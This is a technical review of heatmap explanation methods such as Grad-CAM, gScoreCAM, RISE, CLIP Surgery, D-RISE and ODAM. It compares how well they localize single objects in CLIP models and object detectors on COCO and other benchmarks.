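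Group-CAM masks the image with groups of feature maps. Its scores are uncertain because the paper reports 13.06% on COCO, but its appendix gives 4.52% for what appears to be the same test. A second table in the paper also swaps the RN50x16 scores of XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on PartImageNet.

Chen and colleagues cite an ImageNet-v2 score of 52.5% for a baseline that places a fixed blob in the centre of every photograph and uses no model. Only Score-CAM and gScoreCAM beat this baseline.

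On COCO, even these two methods get only about one box in five right, probably in part because the grid is coarse. The average COCO object covers 4.9% of the image, so a square object of that size is less than three cells across on RN50x16's 12-by-12 grid. If the predicted box extends half a cell too far on every side, the IoU drops to about 0.53.

The procedure also draws only one box per heatmap. If two sheep of equal size stand side by side, a box around both has an IoU of at most 0.5 with either sheep. A heatmap that covers only one sheep can therefore score higher than a heatmap that covers both.

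### Is the lead larger with several objects?

Chen and colleagues claim that gScoreCAM is far more accurate than RISE, HilaCAM and all the other CAM methods, particularly on photographs with several objects, though they acknowledge that Score-CAM performs about as well. On COCO, gScoreCAM led Score-CAM with Otsu's threshold, but with one fixed threshold per method, Score-CAM was ahead by 20.74% to 20.27%.

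The next table compares gScoreCAM's leads on ImageNet-v2 and COCO, with RN50x16 as the CLIP model. A ratio of 2 means gScoreCAM's accuracy was twice the other method's.

| gScoreCAM compared with | Lead on ImageNet-v2 (points) | Lead on COCO (points) | Ratio on ImageNet-v2 | Ratio on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | −1.2 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Group-CAM | 5.8 | 7.8 | 1.11 | 1.59 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.7 | 9.2 | 1.46 | 1.80 |
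| Grad-CAM++ | 12.5 | 11.2 | 1.28 | 2.15 |
| LayerCAM | 12.9 | 11.6 | 1.30 | 2.27 |
| RISE | 15.2 | 13.6 | 1.37 | 2.87 |

gScoreCAM's lead over RISE and most CAM methods is smaller on COCO in points, but larger as a ratio because all the scores are much lower there. Neither comparison is conclusive, since the two datasets use different scoring rules and COCO's objects are smaller.

A more direct test used COCO photographs with only one instance of each class. Chen and colleagues grouped the photographs by whether they contained 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9 classes. IoU fell for every method as the number of classes rose, but least for gScoreCAM. On photographs with four or more classes, gScoreCAM's median IoU was about 0.03 higher than Score-CAM's and 0.07 to 0.10 higher than Grad-CAM's and HilaCAM's.

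This supports a modest advantage over Grad-CAM in crowded scenes. The test didn't include RISE, so it doesn't support the claim about RISE. It also didn't measure the effect of several instances of one class. Photographs with more classes probably contain smaller objects, which could explain the advantage. Chen and colleagues looked at object size separately, but 94% of the COCO targets fell into their smallest size group, so the grouping is too coarse to rule this out.

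A later comparison suggests the opposite. *A closer look at the explainability of Contrastive language-image pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP's ResNet-50 and measured overlap with object masks. gScoreCAM's mean IoU was 28 points higher than Grad-CAM's on a set of ImageNet photographs and 26 points higher on VOC 2012, where photographs can also contain several classes. On COCO the two methods were nearly equal, with 12.98% for gScoreCAM and 13.11% for Grad-CAM.

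On COCO, gScoreCAM still separated the target from the background better than Grad-CAM did. Its average heat was 13 percentage points higher on the target than off it, compared with 2 points for Grad-CAM. This model also has only a 7 by 7 grid. The test is therefore not enough to conclude that gScoreCAM fails with many objects, but it shows that a large lead on COCO with RN50x16 may not carry over to another CLIP model.

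### HilaCAM and the missing HiResCAM

HilaCAM, presumably named after Hila Chefer, is a method for transformers by Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf. Zhao and colleagues call it GAME, and Li and colleagues call it Bi-Modal. HilaCAM is unrelated to HiResCAM, despite the similar name.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers pass information between tokens, and an extra class token collects the information that becomes F_I. HilaCAM follows the attention weights through these layers and uses gradients to make the result specific to the text, whereas HiResCAM doesn't use attention weights.

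The tables by Chen, Li, Zhao and their colleagues don't include HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's scores could substitute for HiResCAM's on an ordinary ResNet, but not on CLIP's CNNs, which end in attention pooling. This pooling weights some positions more than others depending on the image. The gradient therefore varies across positions, so the two methods would produce different maps, and the HiResCAM proof applies to neither.

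Of the methods tested, LayerCAM is the most similar to HiResCAM. On COCO it scored 2.4 points below Grad-CAM with RN50x16 and about the same as Grad-CAM with RN50x4, while on PartImageNet it beat Grad-CAM with both. Keeping each gradient at its own location therefore doesn't guarantee better boxes on CLIP. But LayerCAM drops negative gradients, and HiResCAM might do better or worse because it keeps them.

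The large margin over HilaCAM comes from comparing different models. Chen and colleagues set gScoreCAM on RN50x16 (20.83% on COCO) against HilaCAM on ViT-B/32 (12.82%), which takes smaller images and has a 7 by 7 grid. On the same ViT-B/32, the lead disappears:

| Method on ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-v2 | COCO | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HilaCAM | 47.79 | 12.82 | 11.80 |
| gScoreCAM | 45.26 | 12.73 | 10.67 |

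The appendix reports only 10.10% for gScoreCAM on COCO with this model and doesn't explain the difference. Li and colleagues found a wider gap in HilaCAM's favour with ViT-B/16. HilaCAM's mean IoU on COCO was 18.3%, compared with 13.6% for gScoreCAM. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that gScoreCAM does not generalize well to transformers.

CLIP's ViT-B/32 features allow higher scores than these. Khan and Lee (2026), in *What does CLIP see per token?*, reached 19.07% on COCO with the same model. They compared each patch directly with the word and combined the maps from 25 versions of the image, most of them slightly shifted, which partly makes up for the coarse grid. Much of the error with HilaCAM and gScoreCAM on this model therefore seems to come from the methods.

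### Too little heat or too much

In examples from the appendix, Grad-CAM covers too little of the object and Score-CAM too much. HilaCAM lies in between but sometimes wrongly highlights the corners. These are selected examples, but they fit one of Chen and colleagues' measurements. In 4,000 random samples, about 47% of Grad-CAM's weights were negative, and the average map before the ReLU was negative everywhere, so the ReLU must often remove most of the map. Score-CAM has only positive weights, so the ReLU removes nothing from its map.

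The cosine in the CLIP score probably contributes to Grad-CAM's narrow maps. Doubling every number in F_I leaves the score unchanged, so if F_I were a weighted sum of the activations, gradient times activation would add up to zero over the whole image. In the example where the cat and dog vectors are at right angles, the cat would get 0.35 for "cat" and the dog −0.35. The ReLU would correctly remove the dog. But if the cat were alone in the picture, it would get no heat, because strengthening its activations can't raise a score that is already 1.

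This explanation is rough because attention pooling makes the real calculation more complicated. If it is right, the problem comes from applying a gradient method to a cosine similarity, not from CLIP's features, and HiResCAM would have the same problem.

When an image contains several objects, a heatmap can miss part of the target or spread onto a neighbouring object. In one COCO photograph, Score-CAM highlighted the tennis court along with the racket, and the resulting box had an IoU of 0 with the racket, compared with 0.65 for gScoreCAM.

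Chen and colleagues measured noise by how much the heat changes between neighbouring pixels. Grad-CAM had the cleanest maps, scoring 885, compared with 1,301 for gScoreCAM and 1,363 for Score-CAM, but a cleaner map isn't necessarily a better one. On ten scene classes such as sky and road, which cover 17.5% of the image on average, gScoreCAM's mean IoU was 0.216, compared with 0.190 for Score-CAM and 0.141 for Grad-CAM, so its advantage doesn't come only from drawing smaller regions.

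### Newer methods and what they found on COCO

Grad-CAM has a further problem on CLIP's transformers. Only the class token of the last layer enters the score, so the patches in that layer have zero gradient and Grad-CAM has to use the layer before. Zhao and colleagues' Grad-ECLIP works inside the last attention layer instead:

H(i) = ReLU( λ(i) · Σ_c w_c · v_c(i) )

v_c(i) is the c-th component of patch i's value vector, and w_c is the gradient of the CLIP score with respect to the c-th component of the class token's attention output. λ(i) measures how well the patch's key matches the class token's query, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model itself uses softmax attention instead of λ(i), but a map weighted that way shows heat on very few patches. The looser weight λ(i) makes the map easier to read, but the map's values are no longer the patches' shares of the score.

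Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *Concept Regions Matter*, presented Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), which removes whole regions. It sorts the patches into seven clusters by their embeddings and blocks attention to one cluster at a time. If the score falls from s to sₖ without cluster k, every patch in that cluster gets the heat

wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ)

Two dogs will often share a cluster. CCI then removes both at once, so one dog can't compensate for the loss of the other. But both dogs get the same heatmap value, as does any cat in their cluster.

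It is also somewhat unclear what CCI removes. *Concept Regions Matter* describes blocking attention in every layer, but its supplement describes masking only in the last one. If the supplement is right, other patches may already contain information about the dogs before the masking.

Both groups tested ViT-B/16 on COCO by deleting or inserting pixels in order of heat, up to half the image. They recorded how often CLIP still ranked the right image first for a caption:

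| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer, ignoring the text | 0.171 | 0.125 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.172 | 0.103 |
| HilaCAM | 0.171 | 0.154 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.179 | 0.142 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.125 | 0.158 |
| CCI | 0.065 | 0.181 |

Grad-CAM did no better on this test than a map that doesn't use the text. Grad-ECLIP did much better on deletion with the same features, so most of Grad-CAM's failure here is due to its method.

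There is more reason to be cautious about CCI's large lead. Agarwal and colleagues filled deleted pixels with random noise, yet their scores for the older methods match Zhao and colleagues' to the third decimal place. If they reused those scores from tests with a different fill, part of the lead comes from the fill. Another reason for caution is that CCI measures the effect of removing regions, much as the test does.

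The test is also a weak measure of spill onto distractors, because a COCO caption often names several things, such as a dog and a frisbee, and a good heatmap for the caption should cover all of them.

### Little evidence on RISE

Neither group gives an accuracy score for RISE. Zhao and colleagues judged from example pictures that it performed worst on CLIP, and they left it out of the measurements, partly because of the computation it needs. RISE took 6.2 seconds per image, while Grad-ECLIP took 0.017. Agarwal and colleagues also show RISE only in pictures, and Li and colleagues don't test it. The main evidence against RISE on CLIP's COCO heatmaps is therefore the 7.26% that Chen and colleagues report.

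Part of RISE's trouble may come from its own averaging rather than from CLIP, because the score it averages hardly changes. If showing a small cat raises the CLIP score from 0.20 to 0.22, the cat's heat is only 0.01 above the background average. With 8,000 masks the standard error is about 0.002, so noise would typically lift the hottest background cell about half as far above that average as the cat. Subtracting the average score before weighting the masks would remove nearly all of this noise.

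In other cases, RISE's heatmap may be accurate even though the benchmark counts it as an error. In one of Chen and colleagues' photographs, RISE highlighted two suitcases and the printed word "baggage". The resulting box missed the target, but CLIP reads text, so the word may well have raised its score.

### Where CLIP's own features are at fault

Li and colleagues looked for the fault in CLIP itself by comparing each patch's features directly with the text. The background often matched the text better than the object did. With ResNet-50 on COCO, the average match was 19 percentage points lower on the target than off it. Many hot spots also appeared when the text was empty, so they can't have been evidence for any particular object.

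Their method, CLIP Surgery, makes two changes without retraining. An attention layer normally computes

softmax(a · QKᵀ) V

where Q, K and V are three different versions of the patch features and a is a constant. Li and colleagues found that this links patches with unrelated content. They replaced it with

softmax(a · VVᵀ) V

so that each patch draws mainly on patches that resemble it. They then subtracted the features that all the texts have in common, a remedy for the same kind of arbitrary zero point that Oh and Noh found in ImageNet classifiers. On PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16, the new attention raised the mean IoU from 15.8% to 43.5%, and the subtraction added another 2.8 points.

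On COCO with ResNet-50, CLIP Surgery reached 29.2%, more than twice the score of Grad-CAM or gScoreCAM. CLIP's trained weights therefore contain much better information about where objects are than its unmodified features show. In *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that CLIP directs much of its attention away from the target to irrelevant tokens, and that filtering these tokens out improves its results.

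However, a map that locates an object better doesn't necessarily explain the score better. CLIP Surgery computes its map on a parallel path while the original layers still produce the score, so the map may show where a dog is even if the score came from the grass. CLIP Surgery's deletion score of 0.179 is consistent with this concern, but Zhao and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation. They suggest that CLIP Surgery gives nearly the same heat to the whole object, so deletion doesn't remove the most important pixels first.

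CLIP can give a wrong answer even when its features distinguish the objects in an image. Chen and colleagues show an apple with a paper label reading "iPod", for which CLIP gave "iPod" a score of 99.7% and "Granny Smith" 0.1%. gScoreCAM still highlighted the apple for "Granny Smith" and the label for "iPod". The researchers attribute the error to the task, which allows only one answer for a picture with two valid ones.

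Small objects are a harder case. Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to sort CLIP's errors by whether the heat lay mainly on the foreground or the background. In the ImageNet photographs, the background accounted for only 9.1% of the errors. They then placed objects from 33 classes on new backgrounds and also made versions with much smaller objects. In one of these, CLIP labelled an elephant on a railway track a "freight car". For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, shrinking the object lowered accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0% and raised the background's share of the errors from 15.6% to 33.9%.

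For a small target in a busy scene, heat outside the object may therefore accurately show what CLIP used. It is less certain how often this happens, because the sorting relies on CCI's own heatmaps. A cluster that extends slightly past the edge of a small object also has a larger proportion of its area in the background than it would with a large object, which would raise the background's share even if CLIP had relied on the object.

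## Heatmaps for one object instead of one class

A classifier gives our photograph one score for "dog", and both dogs contribute to it. A heatmap for that score may be hotter on one of them, but a user can't request one for the small dog alone, because the network has no output for that dog. Better channel weights or more masks don't change this.

Object detectors do have such outputs, because they return a list of boxes, each with its own class probabilities. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) divides detectors into two-stage models such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify each one, and one-stage models such as YOLO, which predict boxes and classes directly. With either kind, a heatmap can explain the score of the small dog's box. Segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, allow something similar because a user can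 select one dog's pixels.

### Matching boxes with D-RISE

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted RISE to detectors. Their method, D-RISE, keeps the random masks but changes the number that weights each mask:

1. Choose a target, such as the small dog's box with the class "dog".
2. Run the detector on a masked image and collect all the boxes it proposes.
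3. Compare each proposal with the target by multiplying three values: the IoU of the two boxes, the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, and the proposal's objectness, which is the detector's probability that the box contains any object at all.
4. Use the highest product as the mask's weight.
5. Repeat this for all masks and add up the weighted masks.

A proposal with an IoU of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.36. Because the weight is the product of these values, a box in the wrong place gets a low weight even if the detector gives a high probability that it contains a dog. Faster R-CNN has no objectness score for its final boxes, so D-RISE leaves that factor out. Plain RISE can also run on a detector, but according to *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024), it mainly explains the class and not the location.

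The matching removes RISE's worst problem with several instances. In the earlier toy model, having three dogs reduced the contrast between a dog and the background to 0.125, because any visible dog kept the probability at 1. With D-RISE, hiding the target dog lowers the weight to 0 if the other dogs' boxes don't overlap with it. The target's heat is then 1 and the heat everywhere else is 0.5, however many dogs there are.

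Overlapping dogs are still a problem. If a second dog's box has an IoU of 0.5 with the target's, the weight is still 0.5 when the target is hidden and the second dog is visible. The heat is then 1 on the target, 0.75 on the second dog and 0.625 on the background, so the second dog looks relevant although it isn't needed to detect the target. A cat in the same position wouldn't have this effect, because its class probabilities wouldn't match the target's.

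D-RISE also keeps RISE's constant background, sampling noise and fixed cell size. Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks with a 16 by 16 grid of cells, and report more speckle with a 30 by 30 grid, which needs more masks. In *Efficient and Concise Explanations for Object Detection with Gaussian-Class Activation Mapping Explainer*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) show two neighbouring traffic lights whose D-RISE maps are nearly identical. They warn that much smaller cells could stop the detector from finding anything.

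Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE on a detector whose cues they partly knew. They trained YOLOv3 on photographs with a coloured dot at one corner of every fire hydrant's box, then moved the dot. When the dot made the detector report a hydrant on empty background, D-RISE highlighted the dot. They show only examples and didn't run gradient methods on them, but this is better evidence of faithfulness than heat inside an object's box. On ordinary photographs, D-RISE also highlighted areas outside the object's box, such as the tap above a sink.

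### Gradients of a single detection

The gradient methods start from the score of one box instead of a class score. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, use

ODAM(i) = ReLU( Σₖ Φ(gₖ)(i) · Aₖ(i) )

Here gₖ is the gradient of that box's score, and Φ smooths it with a Gaussian blur whose width depends on the object's size. Without the blur, this is HiResCAM applied to one detection. A box coordinate can also take the place of the score, so a user can ask what determined the left edge of the small dog's box.

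Keeping the gradient at each position, as HiResCAM does, matters much more here than in a ResNet classifier, where pooling makes the gradient equal at every position. In a convolutional detector such as FCOS, a box's score depends mainly on feature-map cells near the object, and the gradient is close to zero elsewhere. This resembles the DiFull test, and Grad-CAM again highlights every dog in the image because it averages the gradient over all positions.

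HiResCAM's proof doesn't cover these detectors. Nguyen and colleagues point out that in the last layer of a one-stage detector, only one cell has a nonzero gradient for a given box. HiResCAM would highlight just that cell, so a useful map has to come from an earlier layer.

Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM, by Yamauchi and Ishikawa, keeps Grad-CAM's channel weight αₖ and multiplies it by a map of where the gradient is large:

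SSGrad-CAM(i) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i) · Sₖ(i) )

Sₖ(i) = |gₖ(i)| / max |gₖ|

Where the average gradient and the local gradient have the same sign, each term in Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM equals HiResCAM's term times |αₖ| / max |gₖ|. This changes the balance between feature maps but not the pattern within each one. The pattern does change where the signs differ. In the earlier example with gradients of +3 at the dog and −1 at the cat, HiResCAM gives 6 and −2, while Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM gives 1 and 0.33, so the cat gets a third of the dog's heat even though it counts against the detection.

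Yamauchi, in *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*, replaces αₖ with an adapted Grad-CAM++ weight, so negative gradients can't cancel heat on a neighbour here either.

The next table compares the methods on an invented feature map with four positions. The small dog is at the first position and the large dog at the third, both with an activation of 2. The gradient for the small dog's box is 3 at the first position and 0 elsewhere.

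| Method | Weight at position i | Small dog (target) | Large dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Gradient at i | 6 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of the whole map | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ODAM | Gradient blurred around i | Below 6 | Near 0 with a narrow blur |
| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM | Average gradient times relative size of the gradient at i | 1.5 | 0 |
| Seg-XRes-CAM, mean over windows of two | Average gradient in the window containing i | 3 | 0 |

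Nguyen and colleagues' G-CAME makes a map in the style of Grad-CAM and multiplies it by a Gaussian mask centred on the detected object. The mask keeps heat off distant objects regardless of which objects the detector used, so good localization is little evidence that the map is faithful. If the detector used the tap to find the sink, the mask could remove the heat on the tap.

### Explaining part of a segmentation map

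*Seg-XRes-CAM*, by Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, applies HiResCAM's idea to segmentation. An earlier method, Seg-Grad-CAM, adds up the class scores of all pixels in a chosen region and runs Grad-CAM on the sum. Like Grad-CAM, it averages the gradients over the whole feature map, so a heatmap for the right-hand bird of two can also highlight the other bird.

Seg-XRes-CAM divides the gradient map into windows, takes the mean or maximum in each, enlarges the result to the map's original size and multiplies it by the activations. This is the same as HiResCAM when each window is one cell, and the same as Grad-CAM when one window covers the whole map and the mean is used. Small windows keep most of the location information, but they can still mix two objects that fall into the same window.

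For comparison, Hasany and colleagues ran RISE with 2,000 masks. They weighted each mask by how much the region's segmentation on the masked image overlapped with its segmentation on the original, as measured by the Dice score. Their four examples are a point on a car, a bird, and regions of the stomach and liver in CT scans. By eye, the RISE maps look more like those from Seg-XRes-CAM than those from Seg-Grad-CAM.

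The similarity to RISE's maps is weak evidence that Seg-XRes-CAM is faithful, because it comes from only four pictures and nobody measured it. A map that just highlighted the chosen region would probably also resemble RISE's, since hiding that region usually changes its segmentation. RISE also makes errors, so its maps can't be treated as the correct answer.

Hasany and colleagues also repeated the segmentation using only the highlighted pixels. Maps with maximum pooling kept more of the image and gave higher Dice scores than maps with mean pooling, which failed completely in one case. Hasany and colleagues acknowledge that their maps tend to be too narrow for the network to reproduce its result from the highlighted pixels alone.

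### Pointing at the right object

In the detector version of the pointing game, a hit requires the hottest pixel to lie on the chosen object, not just any object of its class. It is therefore a better test than the classifier version of whether a heatmap picks out a single instance.

The table shows results on COCO, counting hits inside the object's box. Petsiuk and colleagues tested YOLOv3, Zhao and Chan tested FCOS, Yamauchi tested Faster R-CNN, and Nguyen and colleagues tested YOLOX. The last two rows come from *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) and *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026).

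| Detector | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM | Other method proposed in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 52.3% | 96.6% | – | – |
| FCOS | 26.7% | 82.6% | 91.9% | – |
| Faster R-CNN | 38.9% | 62.4% | 91.6% | 98.1% (Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++) |
| YOLOX | – | 86% | – | 98% (G-CAME) |
| Grounding DINO | 17.5% | 95.0% | 54.3% | 98.9% (Visual Precision Search) |
| DINO | 21.0% | 72.0% | 81.9% | 72.6% (EIVE) |

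Grad-CAM performs far worse than the other methods in every test that includes it, as expected from the formulas. Whether D-RISE or ODAM does better depends on the detector and the settings. Yamauchi gave D-RISE only 1,000 masks, which probably lowered its score. Each group was also testing its own method, which came first in five of the six rows.

Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, is the clearest exception to ODAM's lead. Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ also fell to 19.1% on this detector. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of text and image features, which makes gradients less reliable for locating objects in the image. ODAM did better on DINO, a related detector that doesn't use text. This fits their explanation, although the two tests used different images and probably different layers.

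Visual Precision Search divides the image into regions of similar colour and adds them one at a time. At each step it picks the region that most improves the match with the target when shown and most reduces it when hidden. Its score fell from 98.9% to between 28% and 40% on five detectors in the 2026 test by Xiang and colleagues. They used 50 regions instead of 100, which may partly explain the drop.

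DETR-type detectors have a fixed set of "object queries", each of which collects image features through attention and predicts one box. EIVE combines a query's attention weights from several layers into a heatmap, without gradients or masks. It reached 99.6% on Deformable-DETR, but each query in that model samples only a few selected points, so a compact map is partly a result of the detector's design. Attention weights also show where a query collected features, but not how much those features raised the score.

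Xiang and colleagues compared D-RISE and ODAM on three kinds of photographs, including the low-light images of ExDark and the crowded street scenes of Cityscapes:

| Detector | Dataset | D-RISE | ODAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | COCO | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| DETR | ExDark | 84.0% | 73.4% |
| DETR | Cityscapes | 40.0% | 57.9% |
| Deformable-DETR | COCO | 69.0% | 75.1% |
| Deformable-DETR | ExDark | 88.3% | 82.9% |
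| Deformable-DETR | Cityscapes | 45.8% | 64.8% |

ODAM's lead is largest on the street scenes. D-RISE's cell size could explain this. Its usual 16 by 16 grid would make each cell 128 by 64 pixels on these images, large enough to cover several distant pedestrians.

### How much heat leaks to other objects

To measure how much heat falls on neighbouring objects, Zhao and Chan used their object discrimination index, which is the heat on objects other than the target divided by the heat on all objects. Heat on the background doesn't count, and a lower score is better.

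| Method, with FCOS | COCO, object masks | COCO, boxes | CrowdHuman, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.7% | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 73.2% | 77.3% | 92.0% |
| D-RISE | 66.3% | 71.0% | 95.3% |
| ODAM | 19.5% | 34.8% | 56.9% |

ODAM leaks much less than the other methods. Its COCO score is better with masks than with boxes because a neighbour's box often includes part of the target. In CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowd photographs with about 23 people each, more than half of ODAM's heat on people still falls inside other people's boxes, though overlapping boxes inflate this figure too.

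D-RISE's high leak values may come from its constant background rather than from confusing objects. With a target and four other objects of equal size, that background alone would give a leak of (4 × 0.5) / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 67%, even with unlimited masks. It would also explain why only 9% to 19% of D-RISE's heat fell inside the target's box in all the COCO tests that reported this share, including the one where the hottest pixel was right 95% of the time. Subtracting the average weight, the correction suggested for RISE, would show how much real leakage remains.

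On CrowdHuman, however, D-RISE's hottest pixel was also usually wrong, hitting the target in 1.5% of cases, compared with 95.5% for ODAM. Zhao and Chan explain that class similarity doesn't help separate objects when there is only one class, which fits the calculation for overlapping dogs. But picking a person at random would hit the target about 4% of the time, so the large mask cells or noise probably also contributed.

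Zhao and Chan also trained the detector so that its ODAM maps for different objects would overlap less. The leak on CrowdHuman fell to 51.3%, but insertion and deletion scores on COCO got slightly worse. They suggest this is a trade-off, because a detector whose heatmaps stay on one object uses less context. The training changes the detector, so it can't help explain one already in use.

### Deletion, insertion and missed objects

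Deletion and insertion scores give a less consistent picture. On Faster R-CNN, Yamauchi measured the class probability of each detected box:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.201 | 0.650 |
| D-RISE | 0.154 | 0.781 |
| ODAM | 0.113 | 0.745 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.104 | 0.853 |
| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM | 0.071 | 0.916 |
| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ | 0.055 | 0.942 |

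Grad-CAM++ beats ODAM on both deletion and insertion, although only 15% of its heat lies inside the target's box, compared with 74% for ODAM. Evidently these scores don't penalize heat on other objects much, which matches the invented example with two dogs and a cat. On Grounding DINO, Chen and colleagues found that D-RISE beat ODAM on both scores, with 0.040 against 0.052 for deletion and 0.441 against 0.310 for insertion.

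D-RISE can also explain an object that the detector missed, because the user can supply any box as the target. In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the detector missed a backpack but the heatmap highlighted its straps, so the detector had probably picked up part of the evidence. They argue that gradient methods can't do this because they have no output to start from. However, detectors usually produce many low-confidence boxes, which could serve as starting points, and Chen and colleagues included ODAM in a test on missed objects.

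That test checked whether the detector could find the missed object when shown only the regions the heatmap ranked highest. On COCO, the detector found 26.9% of these objects with D-RISE, 13.8% with ODAM and 41.3% with Visual Precision Search. *PhaseWin* (2026) reports 44.4% for a faster search. Its scores for the older methods are identical to those from Chen and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

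### Time per heatmap

Xiang and colleagues timed the methods on COCO with five DETR-type detectors, using 2,000 masks for D-RISE:

| Method | Seconds per object |
|---|---|
| EIVE | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 to 0.22 |
| ODAM | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| D-RISE | 18 to 56 |
| Visual Precision Search | 63 to 118 |

D-RISE needs less computation per object in crowded photographs, because it uses the same masked images for every box. On Cityscapes it took 7 to 16 seconds per object, even though the images are larger. The search methods must start again for each object. With 100 regions, Visual Precision Search tries 5,050 combinations and runs the detector twice for each, or 10,100 times. *PhaseWin* reduces this to about 2,160 runs on average for missed objects on COCO.
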